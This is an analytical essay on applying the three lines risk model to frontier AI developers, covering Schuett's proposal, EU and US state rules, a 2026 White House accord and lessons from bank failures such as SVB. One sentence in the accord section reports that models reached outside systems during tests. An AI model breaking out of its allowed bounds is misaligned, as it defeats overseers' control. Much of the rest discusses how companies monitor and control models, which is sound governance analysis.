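# Whether the Three Lines of Defense Model Can Govern Frontier and Agentic AI

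## The three lines model and the decisions an AI company has to take

The three lines model divides the work of managing risk inside an organization among three groups. The people who build and sell a product form the first line and are responsible for the risks it creates. Risk and compliance specialists form the second line, which advises and challenges the first. Internal auditors form the third line. They are independent of management, check the other two lines and report to the board. The model, formerly called "three lines of defense", developed in financial firms and spread to most large companies. Researchers have since proposed it for developers of advanced AI.

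The three lines model is meant to prevent two teams from each assuming that the other has a danger covered, which can happen in any company with risk managers, lawyers, security staff, quality inspectors and auditors. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, wrote the versions of the model that most practitioners know. According to the IIA's *The Three Lines of Defense in Effective Risk Management and Control* (2013), in the worst case such teams do little more than argue about whose job a task is. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, points out that AI developers have the same difficulty, because responsibility for an AI system's risks could plausibly lie with the engineers, the lawyers or the governance team.

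### Four actors and three lines

The IIA's 2020 paper has four actors in it, and the three lines sit inside two of them.

The board ("governing body" in the paper) answers to stakeholders for how the organization is run. It decides how much risk the organization will accept and gives management the authority and money to pursue the organization's objectives within that limit. The board has to delegate because, according to another IIA text on the model, most board members have other jobs and meet a few times a year.

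Management includes both the first and second lines. First-line staff provide the product and manage its risks, and the IIA counts support departments such as human resources among them. Second-line staff supply "expertise, support, monitoring and challenge" on risk. Their head, often a chief risk officer, may have a direct line to the board. But according to the paper, the second line is never fully independent of management, whatever its reporting lines, because its advice and challenge are part of how management makes decisions.

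Internal audit is the third actor and the whole of the third line. It provides assurance, which is an evidence-backed statement, from someone independent of the work, that controls are adequate and working. Internal audit protects its independence by answering to the board, having unrestricted access to people and data, and planning its work without interference. It also takes no part in management decisions and declines to give assurance on anything it has recently run.

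External assurance providers, the fourth actor, are auditors or evaluators from outside the company. The company uses them because a law requires it or because the board or management wants a further check.

The board delegates downward and receives separate reports from management and internal audit. It hires and fires the head of audit, and can meet with that person without any managers present. Management and internal audit also coordinate with each other so that they neither duplicate work nor leave gaps. All the roles operate at the same time. According to a footnote in the IIA paper, the numbering of the lines implies no sequence, though it misleads many readers.

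### One release decision

Suppose a company has trained a frontier model, an AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. It wants to sell the model as an AI agent, a system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and taking actions with little human direction between steps. Customers would let the agent write and run software on their own machines.

The board approved a safety framework long before the launch. The framework is a published policy on which capabilities trigger which tests, safeguards and approvals. Under it, a model that can break into well-protected computer systems unaided needs stronger safeguards before anyone outside the company may use it.

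As the first line, the research lead's team runs the tests, finds the model just short of that threshold, adds some filters and proposes a release date. Schuett assigns the lowest level of first-line responsibility to research leads or product managers and the highest to one executive, such as the chief technology officer. He advises against splitting the top responsibility among several executives because that dilutes it.

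The risk team now asks whether the testers gave the model the tools that a real attacker would have, and how it scored with more time. The chief risk officer wants two more weeks of testing, but the head of product does not. The chief executive sides with the head of product, and the chief risk officer takes the disagreement to the board's risk committee.

Internal audit has no vote on the release. Its auditors examine whether the company followed its framework: whether the tests in the release file took place, whether anyone moved the threshold after seeing the scores, and whether the risk team saw all the results or only some of them. They can do this while testing is under way, and they report their findings to the board's audit committee. Meanwhile, an outside evaluator tests the model independently.

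So the board has a proposal from management, a dissent from the chief risk officer, an audit finding and an outside opinion. The board can let the release go ahead or hold it back, and in the extreme case it can replace the chief executive.

The example also exposes two gaps. The IIA's text gives the second line a right to challenge but does not mention a veto, and it sets no deadline for a disagreement to reach the board. A company that adopts the model has to write both rules itself. These omissions may be tolerable in a bank or a factory, where there is usually time to resolve a disagreement, but there may not be enough time with AI agents.

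### What internal audit is not

Three other activities look like internal audit, and AI companies already do all of them. The best known is the financial audit, in which outside accountants give an opinion on a company's accounts. Internal auditors may look at finances too, but the IIA's glossary also lists compliance, operations and technology as subjects for their work.

Model evaluation measures what an AI model can do or tends to do. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults. Both examine the product, while internal audit examines how the company manages the product's risks, including the quality of its evaluations. Auditors can also use these techniques. Schuett suggests that the third line could commission a red team to find out whether the first two lines missed anything. He cites the outside experts whom OpenAI asked to look for ways of misusing its image generator DALL·E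 2 before release. The same attack is first-line work if the development team orders it to fix its own product. The distinction depends on who commissions the work and who sees any unfavorable results.

Schuett stresses that "internal audit" refers to a particular unit that is independent of management, so not every audit a company carries out on itself counts. A safety team that reviews a colleague's model and reports to the head of research does useful work, but it is part of management.

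### Where the model came from and how it has changed

Nobody is sure who invented the model. Schuett mentions theories that trace it to the military, sport and quality control. In 1999 the Basel Committee, where central banks and bank supervisors agree on standards, proposed a similar arrangement for overseeing risk. The first explicit uses probably date from 2003, in a report by the UK's Financial Services Authority and a paper by Roman Kräussl. The practice must be somewhat older, because the British regulator was describing an approach that many firms had already adopted, according to *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), an article by Protecht, which sells risk-management software.

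The financial crisis of 2007–2008 made the model popular. Failures of risk management had helped cause the crisis, and supervisors began to recommend the three lines as a remedy. Schuett notes that they did so although no good study had shown that the model reduces risk. European associations of risk managers and internal auditors published a diagram of the model in 2010. The IIA adapted that diagram for its 2013 paper, and the Basel Committee wrote the three lines into its governance principles for banks in 2015.

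The 2013 paper is the stricter of the IIA's two best-known versions of the model. It names the departments that typically make up the second line, including compliance, security and financial control. It says risk management is normally strongest with three separate and clearly identified lines, and it treats combining them as an exception, mainly for small organizations. Its diagram places senior management above the lines, next to the board.

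In 2020 the IIA moved the first two lines inside management and recast all three as roles. A team, or even one person, may now hold both first-line and second-line roles. The IIA also dropped "Defense" from the name, explaining in its announcement that decisions about risk are as much about seizing opportunities as about defensive moves (IIA, 2020). That answered what Compliance Week's *Comparing the IIA's new 'Three Lines Model' to the old one* calls a principal criticism of the old version, its preoccupation with guarding against risk. Other complaints, listed in an IIA paper and reproduced in a slide deck from the conference organizer GLC Europe, were that the word "lines" suggested silos and that the old diagram left the board "floating above the organization".

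The extra flexibility makes the three lines model weaker as a safeguard. Under the 2020 text, an AI company could have the same team build the protections for an AI system and judge whether they suffice, and still say it follows the three lines model.

The IIA has revised the model again. Its *Statements of Position* page dates the new version to July 8, 2026 and names boards as the primary audience. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the new version keeps the core structure and says more about independence, coordination and overlapping duties. Protecht also finds no material change.

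The risk-management commentator Norman Marks is less satisfied in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines*. He welcomes a second line that supports the first instead of overseeing it, though the 2020 paper had already described the second line in nearly the same words. He objects that the definition now fits almost anyone. An information security team, for example, runs controls, which is first-line work, and also advises and challenges others, which is second-line work. Marks doubts that the model would change any decision a board takes. He also recalls asking the IIA's leaders in 2013 what the model was for. They told him they meant it to explain internal audit's place among neighboring functions and did not intend it as a governance framework for organizations to adopt.

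While the 2026 text was in draft, the Society for Corporate Governance (2026), an association of corporate secretaries and company lawyers, asked the IIA to state that the model is a conceptual framework, not a checklist or benchmark for boards. If that reading is right, a company that says it has three lines has told outsiders fairly little about whether it could stop a dangerous release.

### How many organizations use it

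In a 2015 survey of internal auditors, 75% of respondents said that their organization followed the IIA's version of the three lines model. The IIA's *Who Owns Risk* (2015) reports 14,518 respondents in 166 countries, though not all of them answered every question. Schuett notes that the 75% also leaves out people who had never heard of the model. FM magazine's *Using three lines of defence to manage internal controls* cites a lower figure from a global survey of internal auditors, in which 56% of organizations used the model and regarded internal audit as the third line.

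Schuett also cites a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, which found that 88% had implemented the model, and 96% among financial institutions. In the newest survey, reported in the IIA's *Collaboration Without Compromise*, 72% of the 3,235 audit and risk professionals who answered in late 2025 said that their organization used the model to divide duties between the second and third lines.

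These numbers are self-reports from a profession whose own institute promotes the model, so they are weak evidence of what organizations do in practice. In the same 2025 survey, 32% of respondents said their head of internal audit also ran or had duties in a second-line function, which the model permits only with safeguards. Many organizations evidently use the model without fully separating its second and third lines.

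### Four decisions and the time they allow

The release in the example is one of four kinds of decision an AI company has to govern. The four differ greatly in how much time people have to think. The times below are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Decision | Time available | Who can take part in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a training run | Weeks to months | All three lines, and the board at its regular meetings |
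| Use a model internally | Days to weeks, or none if no rule requires approval | The first and second lines; the board only if it has asked to hear |
| Release a model | Weeks to a few months | All three lines, the board and outside evaluators |
| Permit or halt an agent's live action | Seconds to minutes | Automatic controls and staff on duty, under rules set earlier |

Training a frontier model uses many chips for weeks or months. Developers save copies of the model along the way and can test one before deciding whether to continue. A pause costs money, but training can resume from the last copy, so this decision suits a committee reasonably well.

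Internal deployment is a company's use of its own model for its own work, before or without any public release. Engineers might have the model write code, including code for training its successor. Of the four decisions, this is the easiest to take without noticing. A public release has a launch date and waiting customers, so someone has to sign off on it. Internal use can begin as soon as the model works, and the second line may never hear of it unless the company has a rule about it.

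Release decisions allow more deliberation, and they also vary more in how reversible they are. A company can withdraw access to a model it runs on its own servers, but if it publishes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves, it cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded.

Once deployed, an agent may take hundreds of actions in an hour, such as deleting a database or sending a payment. No risk officer can review each one, and a board that meets every few months cannot review any of them in time. People can still govern these actions, but mostly in advance. When the company in the example approves its agent's release, it also decides what the agent may do without asking and who, or what, can stop it.

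## How the model has been applied to AI companies

One researcher first proposed applying the three lines model to AI. Parts of the model have since appeared in a European code of practice, two American state laws and an agreement that six companies signed at the White House. The proposal has no legal force, but it is the most specific of these documents about who should do what, so it is a useful standard for assessing the others.

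### A plan for each line

When Schuett wrote his 2022 paper, later published in *AI & Society*, he found no concrete plan for using the model in a company that builds AI. The consultancy PwC had covered it briefly in a blog post, and the US standards agency NIST had recommended it in a playbook without explaining how to carry it out. His own plan is for big technology companies, such as Google and Microsoft, and what he called medium-sized research labs, such as DeepMind and OpenAI.

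His first line consists of research and product leads, up to the executive in charge of technology or science. Besides building the product, they look for its risks, for instance by studying past incidents or running war games. They also reduce those risks, perhaps by training the model further on selected data or giving customers access only through the company's own servers, and keep the board informed.

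The second line is a risk team under a chief risk officer, together with the legal and compliance staff. Big technology companies already had risk teams in 2022, but those teams focused mostly on lawsuits and reputation. Schuett would expand their duties rather than create a separate AI team, because a new team could make it unclear who is responsible. The research labs usually had no risk team and would have to create one or assign the work to someone. Lawyers belong to the second line if they only write opinions, but to the first line if they make the compliance decisions.

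Most AI companies also have people working on technical safety, ethics or policy, but Schuett advises against using them as the second line because they rarely think of risk management as their job. This advice is hard for a small lab to follow, because those teams may be the only people outside the project who understand the AI model well enough to challenge the researchers.

Internal audit is the third line. Big technology companies had audit departments that paid little attention to AI's effects on society, so Schuett would have them assign some of their auditors to AI. The labs would have to set up internal audit from scratch, with at least one person. An ethics board could share the work if it were independent of management.

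### Three arguments and the objections to them

Schuett first argues that the model closes gaps in coverage. A gap can arise because nobody is responsible for a risk, because two teams each think the other is, or because the responsible person lacks the time, knowledge or information to deal with it. Suppose engineers start using a new AI agent on their own code before its release. The research lead may assume that the security team is watching the agent, while the security team thinks it is responsible only for released products. Nobody then assesses the risk, and the company judges its total risk acceptable when it is not. The three lines model gives every risk an owner close to the work and has auditors check the whole arrangement for gaps.

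Schuett responds to the objection that gaps in responsibility are rare and concern only minor risks by citing the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures that includes cases rated moderate or severe. He admits that no public data show how many of these cases came from such gaps. The database is therefore weak support, since a model can fail badly even when everyone knows who was responsible for testing it. Schuett also addresses the objection that good people matter more than a good structure, and he thinks a company needs both.

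The second argument is that the Three Lines model exposes practices that seem sound but do not work. A team might rely on a single list of risk types, plan for misuse by customers but forget that someone could steal the AI model before its release, or enter a score on the wrong line of a spreadsheet. Internal auditors look for such faults and report them to the board, which can press management to fix them.

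Schuett accepts that AI companies assess their leading models extensively before release, but he would not count on their care growing in step with the danger. A company might also argue that some of its staff already do what auditors do. Schuett knew of none whose main job was to test whether risk management works, or who were independent of management in the way the audit profession expects. He considers this one of his best arguments, though it depends on auditors being able and willing to find the faults.

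The third argument is that internal auditors give the board another source of information inside the company. Directors have to oversee executives, but most of what they know comes from those executives. The board can act on what it learns from auditors, for example by replacing a chief executive who keeps putting profit before safety or by blocking a partnership with the military.

Outside auditors could also inform the board. Schuett thinks they should supplement internal audit, not replace it, because they lack context, companies withhold sensitive research from them, and they see the company at only one moment. He also considers a complaint from other industries that internal auditors arrive too late and side with the managers they are supposed to check. He attributes this to how companies set up their audit teams and whom they hire. If he is right, a company gains little from adopting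 the model unless it also sets up its audit team well and hires the right people.

The arguments support internal audit more strongly than the three lines model as a whole, because the second and third would apply almost unchanged to a company with good auditors and no formal second line. Only the first argument, about gaps, depends on the full division of labor.

Schuett lists four more benefits but does not put much weight on them. The model might reduce duplicated work, improve a company's reputation, help it hire risk specialists and make borrowing cheaper. He describes his main case for the model as theoretical and often reliant on "abstract plausibility considerations". He asked other researchers to test it through interviews or case studies of AI companies, but expected confidentiality to make this difficult.

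### What has changed since 2022

The leading developers are no longer "medium-sized research labs." Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building capacity for independent evaluation. The cost of a third line was a serious consideration for a lab in 2022, but it is no longer a good reason to go without one, because a company that can spend this much can afford an internal audit department.

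The same announcement weakens Schuett's case against relying on outside auditors, because Accenture's evaluators are to work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. They can observe a model's training, follow decisions about its release and talk to staff over time, so they should have far more context than a visiting auditor. Anthropic concedes that nobody has yet set standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report. The arrangement therefore depends on terms that each company negotiates for itself.

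In 2022 Schuett found no mention of the three lines model in the big technology companies' securities filings, although the companies all seemed to have internal audit. The AI labs did not appear to use the model either. Stock exchange rules could push a developer toward a third line once it goes public, but perhaps not quickly. *IIA urges SEC to reject NYSE audit proposal* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the IIA opposes a plan to give newly listed companies up to five years to set up internal audit. Under such a rule, a developer newly listed in New York could release several generations of models before it had any internal auditors.

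Schuett also wondered whether regulation would one day require the model. The European Union has since come close.

### The European code

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers the most capable models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk". The chapter doesn't use the name "three lines", but the structure it sets out closely resembles the IIA's diagram.

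Companies that sign the chapter agree to assign four responsibilities. Oversight belongs to a committee of the board or another independent body. The executives who run research and product development own the risks, and they delegate parts of this responsibility to the managers under them. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the risk owners. Finally, someone such as a head of internal audit provides assurance to the board, with outside help where appropriate.

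The Code is stricter than the IIA's 2020 text on one point, because it does not let the executive who supports and monitors also run research or product development. The Code's signatories also promise these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Including computing power is unusual in a governance document but sensible, because a risk team that cannot run its own tests on a large model has to rely on what the developers tell it.

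The Code is less strict about the third line. A company must fit the four responsibilities to its own structure, and internal auditors have a role only if the company has them. The arrangement with a chief risk officer and a head of audit is a safe harbor, which means that a company that follows it can presume it has met its commitment, but may try to do so another way. Smaller companies can use lighter versions.

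Signatories also commit to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The Code does not specify which of the four groups makes that judgment, so a chief risk officer has no veto unless the company grants one.

The AI Act, which is binding, backs the Code. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code in 2025, while xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign. It must still obey the Act, but it has made no commitment about who monitors whom.

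### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, the internal governance practices that put the company's safety processes into effect.

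The statute does not specify what those practices must be. A company could satisfy the clause by describing either three separate lines or a single committee of product executives. But if the company breaks its own framework or makes false statements about it, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. This creates a bad incentive, because a vague framework is safer for the company than a precise one.

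Two other clauses have more substance. The first requires developers to explain how they review risk assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The second requires them to give employees who work on serious safety risks an anonymous reporting channel, and to pass their reports to officers and directors at least every quarter. Warnings therefore have a legally guaranteed route to the board that avoids the employee's own manager, although this depends on somebody deciding to complain.

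The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to put named senior staff in charge of compliance and forbidden them to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced much of this with text close to California's, including the requirement to describe internal governance. The amendments removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases, which was the only rule in either state that would have directly stopped a launch. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

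### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The accord has one page of text and one page of signatures.

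Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection for frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in training and after release. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and they should also keep models from breaking into technical systems in unintended ways.
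2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this. It receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors.

The clause about breaking into systems was prompted by recent disclosures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that their models had reached outside systems during tests.

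The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards. The Accord states that its measures create no legal duty for now, though it may eventually make sense to turn them into law. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them. *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The objection is fair, though it applies almost as well to California's law.

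The Accord originally had no dates. On December 3, the companies agreed on some with a White House task force, which had adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The White House's list of the companies includes SpaceX, which had bought xAI. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports the main promise, which is that by the end of 2026 each company will have its own internal team and an outside auditor in place "to monitor model safety". By then the companies will also announce how they plan to introduce the technical controls. Minimum internal standards for the controls must be in place by January 31, 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have the board committee meet by the same day to review compliance.

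The order of these steps is odd because the companies will hire people to check controls a month before they must have minimum standards to check them against, and the board committee may review compliance before the standards exist. Early hiring lets an auditor get to know the company. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so the committee may have little to discuss besides plans at its first meetings.

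### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | Who fills each line | Who reports to whom | Who may stop a release | What is enforceable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuett's proposal (2022) | First: research and product leads. Second: risk team, legal and compliance. Third: internal audit | Chief risk officer to the chief executive and the board's risk committee; head of audit to the audit committee | Management, or the board through its power over management | Nothing |
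| EU Code (2025) | First: research and product executives. Second: an executive without those duties. Third: internal audit or an equivalent, if the company has one | Assurance providers to the board or another independent body | The company, which promises to stop if risks are unacceptable; the Commission can ask for a restriction, withdrawal or recall | The AI Act behind the Code, through fines |
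| California's SB 53 (in force 2026) | The company decides and describes its choice | Anonymous staff reports go to officers and directors every quarter | The company | Publishing a framework and following it |
| New York's RAISE Act (in force 2027) | The company decides and describes its choice | The company decides | The company | Publishing a framework and following it |
| White House Accord (2026) | First: teams that run the controls. Second or third: an internal checking team | Control teams, internal auditors and external auditors to an independent board committee | Nobody named | Nothing |

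None of the five schemes gives the second line a veto. The Accord has clearer reporting lines to the board than any scheme except Schuett's, but it is unenforceable. The state laws are enforceable but require almost no particular structure. Only the EU combines a recognizable three lines structure with a regulator that can act against an AI model, and even there the structure is voluntary.

### What kind of line is the Accord's internal team?

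The table leaves open whether the Accord's internal checking team belongs to the second or third line, since the team has some features of each.

Mascellino describes the team as checking whether controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended, which is an auditor's task and close to the definition of assurance. The board committee is also supposed to hear from "internal and external auditors", and this team is the most obvious candidate for the internal role.

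Other evidence makes the internal team look like a risk team. *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (The Hitavada, 2026) reports a speech in which Zuckerberg described the layers of oversight as starting with internal risk reviews and then extending to outside auditors. The December statement gives the team the job of monitoring model safety, which is second-line work. The team must also make sure that somebody fixes the faults it finds, which can easily draw it into management's work. Above all, the Accord calls for an independent outside auditor and an independent board committee, but Mascellino's description doesn't include a requirement that the internal team be independent.

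The team has an auditor's task and probably an auditor's access to the board, but it isn't guaranteed an auditor's independence. This affects the release decision described earlier, in which a chief risk officer wanted two more weeks of testing and the head of product did not.

If the company treats the team as internal audit, its members will check whether the tests took place and whether anyone moved the threshold. They will not argue for the two weeks, because auditors stay out of management decisions. The Accord does not assign that job to anyone else, so a company could implement all four layers and still have no one responsible for challenging the release beforehand.

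If the company treats the team as a risk function, someone will argue for the two weeks. But the team then belongs to management, and the chief executive can overrule it. The board committee also loses its independent source inside the company, which was the point of Schuett's third argument. It then has to rely on the outside auditor to learn whether the executives dismissed a warning.

The worst result comes when the same people help design safeguards and then assess them for the board. For example, a team might ask for more testing, settle for extra filters and help design them. When it reports to the board a few weeks later on whether the filters work, its members have a reason to conclude that they do.

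A company can avoid this by splitting the team in two and letting the board appoint and dismiss the head of the auditing half. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have already agreed to something similar in Europe, where the Code separates monitoring from assurance. Meta has not, and it could meet the December deadline and comply with the Accord by giving its existing safety staff a new name.

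## What bank failures and research say about the model as a whole

The European code and the White House Accord borrow a structure that banks have used for more than twenty years. For such a popular model, there is little evidence from banks that it works. A British parliamentary commission condemned the way banks used the three lines, scholars have raised several objections, and supervisors documented in unusual detail how all three lines were failing at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023. Hardly anyone has compared companies that run the model well with similar companies that don't.

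### The Parliamentary Commission's verdict

*Changing banking for good* (2013), a report by the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, concluded that the three lines model "appears to have promoted a wholly misplaced sense of security". Parliament had appointed the commission, with members from both houses, in July 2012 to investigate standards in banking. According to UK Parliament's *Banking Commission publishes report on changing banking for good* (2013), the immediate reason was the scandal over LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate that banks had manipulated. Taxpayers had also recently paid for bank rescues, at a cost that peaked at £133 billion.

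The Commission gave several reasons. Banks had blurred the responsibilities of the lines, and staff in risk, compliance and internal audit lacked the status to challenge the colleagues who brought in revenue. Much of the work had become "a box-ticking exercise", in which people followed procedures without using their judgment. The Commission criticized the same habit in the sale of payment protection insurance. Banks mis-sold it on a large scale while senior executives kept to their own reading of the regulator's detailed rules and neglected the broader duty to treat customers fairly. An AI company could make the same mistake if its risk team confirmed that engineers had run every required test but never asked whether they were the right tests.

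The Commission could summon witnesses and documents, and the evidence it took fills seven of the report's nine volumes. It had also studied HBOS, one of the banks that failed in the financial crisis. The Commission's work is good evidence of how the lines broke down but weaker evidence about the model itself, because it was investigating scandals and its conclusions do not compare the banks involved with banks that used three lines and stayed out of trouble.

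Despite its harsh verdict, the Commission wanted banks to keep the three lines, separate them properly and give the second and third more authority. It said a bank should not be able to dismiss or discipline its chief risk officer, head of compliance or head of internal audit without the agreement of the non-executive directors, who sit on the board but do not work in the company's management. A named non-executive director should be personally responsible for protecting the independence of each of these three people.

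The Commission also favored giving risk and compliance staff a say in the performance reviews of front-line staff. It warned against the reverse, because people who depend on front-line staff for a good review will find it harder to challenge them. Compliance staff who help develop a product may also have trouble policing it later, which is the danger described earlier for the Accord's internal checking team.

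Its most ambitious proposal was to assign every key responsibility in a bank to a specific senior person. That person could delegate tasks or make decisions in a committee but would remain answerable for the result. "A buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere," the Commission wrote. If a regulator took successful action against the bank, the responsible executives would have to show that they took all reasonable steps to prevent the failure. Executives who changed jobs would write a handover certificate listing the problems their successors should know about. Parliament has since enacted a regime of this kind, as the chair of its Treasury Committee noted at a later hearing.

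The Commission said that "mere organisational change" was very unlikely to be enough on its own, and that some banks with serious governance problems had come close to best practice on paper. Banks had used the three lines badly, and the Commission thought they could use them better. But it also thought that no organization chart would protect a bank where pay and status favored the people taking the risks.

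### Objections from scholars and practitioners

*Three Lines of Defence* (Davies and Zhivitskaya, 2018) discusses the complaint that spreading responsibility for risk over three groups reduces accountability. Schuett quotes its summary of the complaint: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". In an AI company, a research lead might approve a release because the risk team did not object, while the risk team said nothing because it expected the auditors to find any serious problem.

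The usual reply, which the model's text supports, is that each line has its own duty, so the research lead cannot treat silence from the risk team as permission. Whether this is true of a particular company depends on whether someone has written down who holds each duty, which is why the Commission cared so much about individuals.

Another objection is that risk staff may not realize they see only what the first line chooses to show them. Schuett takes this problem from Zhivitskaya's 2015 thesis, *The practice of risk oversight since the global financial crisis*, which draws on 61 interviews and 17 weeks inside major financial institutions in London. Under the model, internal auditors can detect the problem by comparing what the first line knew with what it passed on, but only if they decide to look. The thesis also contains anecdotes for and against the model, and a complaint that extra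 layers of oversight are bureaucratic and expensive.

Davies and Zhivitskaya also ask whether the model gives a false sense of security, and point out that outsiders do little to validate firms' controls. *Whose Line Is It Anyway?* (2015), by the consulting firm Oliver Wyman, defends the model against this sort of criticism. It argues that institutions adopt the three lines half-heartedly and get "half-baked" results. It considers the principles sound: people who benefit from taking risks should be accountable for them, and because such people tend to be optimistic and think short-term, somebody independent should check them.

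Oliver Wyman advises companies on such matters, so it has an interest in the view that the model needs only better implementation. The argument is also hard to refute, because one can say of any failed bank that it adopted the model half-heartedly. The consultants do list five signs that an institution has adopted the model in name only. The argument would be much stronger if a defender applied such a list to banks before anyone knew which would get into trouble.

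Mabwe, Ring and Webb (2017) write in *Operational risk and the three lines of defence in UK financial institutions* that firms are struggling with the qualitative side of managing operational risk, particularly its governance, where the three lines model has become standard. Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, so it is the closest banking equivalent to the risks of running an AI agent.

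*The three lines of defence*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, reports that banks find the model simple in theory but have had to revise it almost constantly. HSBC, Deutsche Bank and Santander are among those that have changed their frameworks. Some banks added intermediate lines, and others began assigning staff to a line by what they do instead of by department. Banks also placed risk controllers inside the first line, which was costly and left that line top-heavy.

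This constant revision may mean that the model does not fit, or that banks are learning. The Financial Markets Standards Board takes the second view. Its *3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023) calls the model "a force for good" and lists problems that arise in practice, with possible remedies suggested by market participants and regulators. An AI company that adopts the three lines should expect years of similar adjustment, which banks had time for because their products changed slowly compared with frontier models.

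The most basic objection to the model is that nobody has shown that it works. In a 2013 passage that Schuett quotes, Power, Ashby and Palermo wrote that its effectiveness was "not based on any clear evidence". Five years later, Davies and Zhivitskaya still called it untested.

Schuett accepts this, but he stresses that a lack of evidence for the model is not evidence against it. He offers some reasons for the lack, which he calls speculative. Researchers cannot run randomized trials on the structure of large companies. Practitioners care mostly about financial results, so scholars have an incentive to study those. Companies also implement the model in so many ways that comparing them is difficult, a point Schuett credits to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. He concludes that AI companies should ask how to implement the model effectively, not whether the model itself is effective.

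That is sensible advice for a company, but regulators and customers still have to ask which version the company follows and what evidence it has for that version.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets grew from $71 billion to over $211 billion between 2019 and 2021, and it put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss from selling bonds and a plan to raise new capital. Customers withdrew over $40 billion the next day. SVB's managers expected them to withdraw $100 billion more on March 10, and California's bank regulator closed the bank that morning. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation later estimated that the failure cost its deposit insurance fund about $16.1 billion.

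SVB is a better test of the three lines model than the banks that failed in 2008, because the model was standard by the time SVB failed and supervisors had examined the bank against it. On May 31, 2022, about nine months before the failure, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2023) and the Californian regulator sent SVB's board a confidential letter, which became public after the collapse. In it, they criticized the board, the risk function and internal audit in turn. The Federal Reserve later reviewed the case and its own role in it. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) acknowledges that the reviewers had the benefit of hindsight and finished in less than seven weeks. The supervisors who wrote the letter did not know that the bank would fail, so their criticisms deserve particular weight.

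SVB's first line concentrated on short-term profit. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*, senior managers' pay depended on earnings and shareholder returns and did not take risk into account. The bank had breached its own limit on long-term interest rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it responded by assuming that customers would keep their deposits in the bank longer, which lowered the measured risk without changing the bank's investments. Around the same time, managers began to remove hedges, the financial contracts that protected the bank against rising rates.

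They handled a shortage of ready cash in a similar way. SVB had to run stress tests to see whether it could survive a period of heavy withdrawals. At the end of August 2022, the 30-day test showed a shortfall of roughly $18 billion. In October, managers changed two of the test's assumptions, which lowered the amount of cash the bank appeared to need by about $13 billion. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* notes that the managers' intention is unclear. The managers also took some steps to raise more cash but had not finished when the run began. An AI company would do much the same if it rescored a test of dangerous capabilities until its model fell below the threshold.

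The second line should have challenged these changes, but it was poorly placed to do so. SVB's risk committees could only advise, did not need charters and did not have a clear way to escalate every type of risk. Committees run by the business lines made most of the decisions. A consulting firm had assessed the bank's risk management in 2020 and helped with a plan to improve it. Neither the board, the managers nor the chief risk officer noticed that the plan was failing until supervisors began to find faults. The chief risk officer left in April 2022, and a committee of senior risk officers, many of them new, ran the risk function until the bank found a replacement in December.

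Internal audit could have told the board how weak the second line was, but the chief auditor left it out of the 2020 and 2021 audit plans despite clear signs of trouble. The auditors' reports to the board's audit committee lacked basic elements, such as a discussion of bad audit results and plans for fixing overdue problems. The committee's members had not made clear what they needed to know, and they did not press the chief auditor on what internal audit was leaving out.

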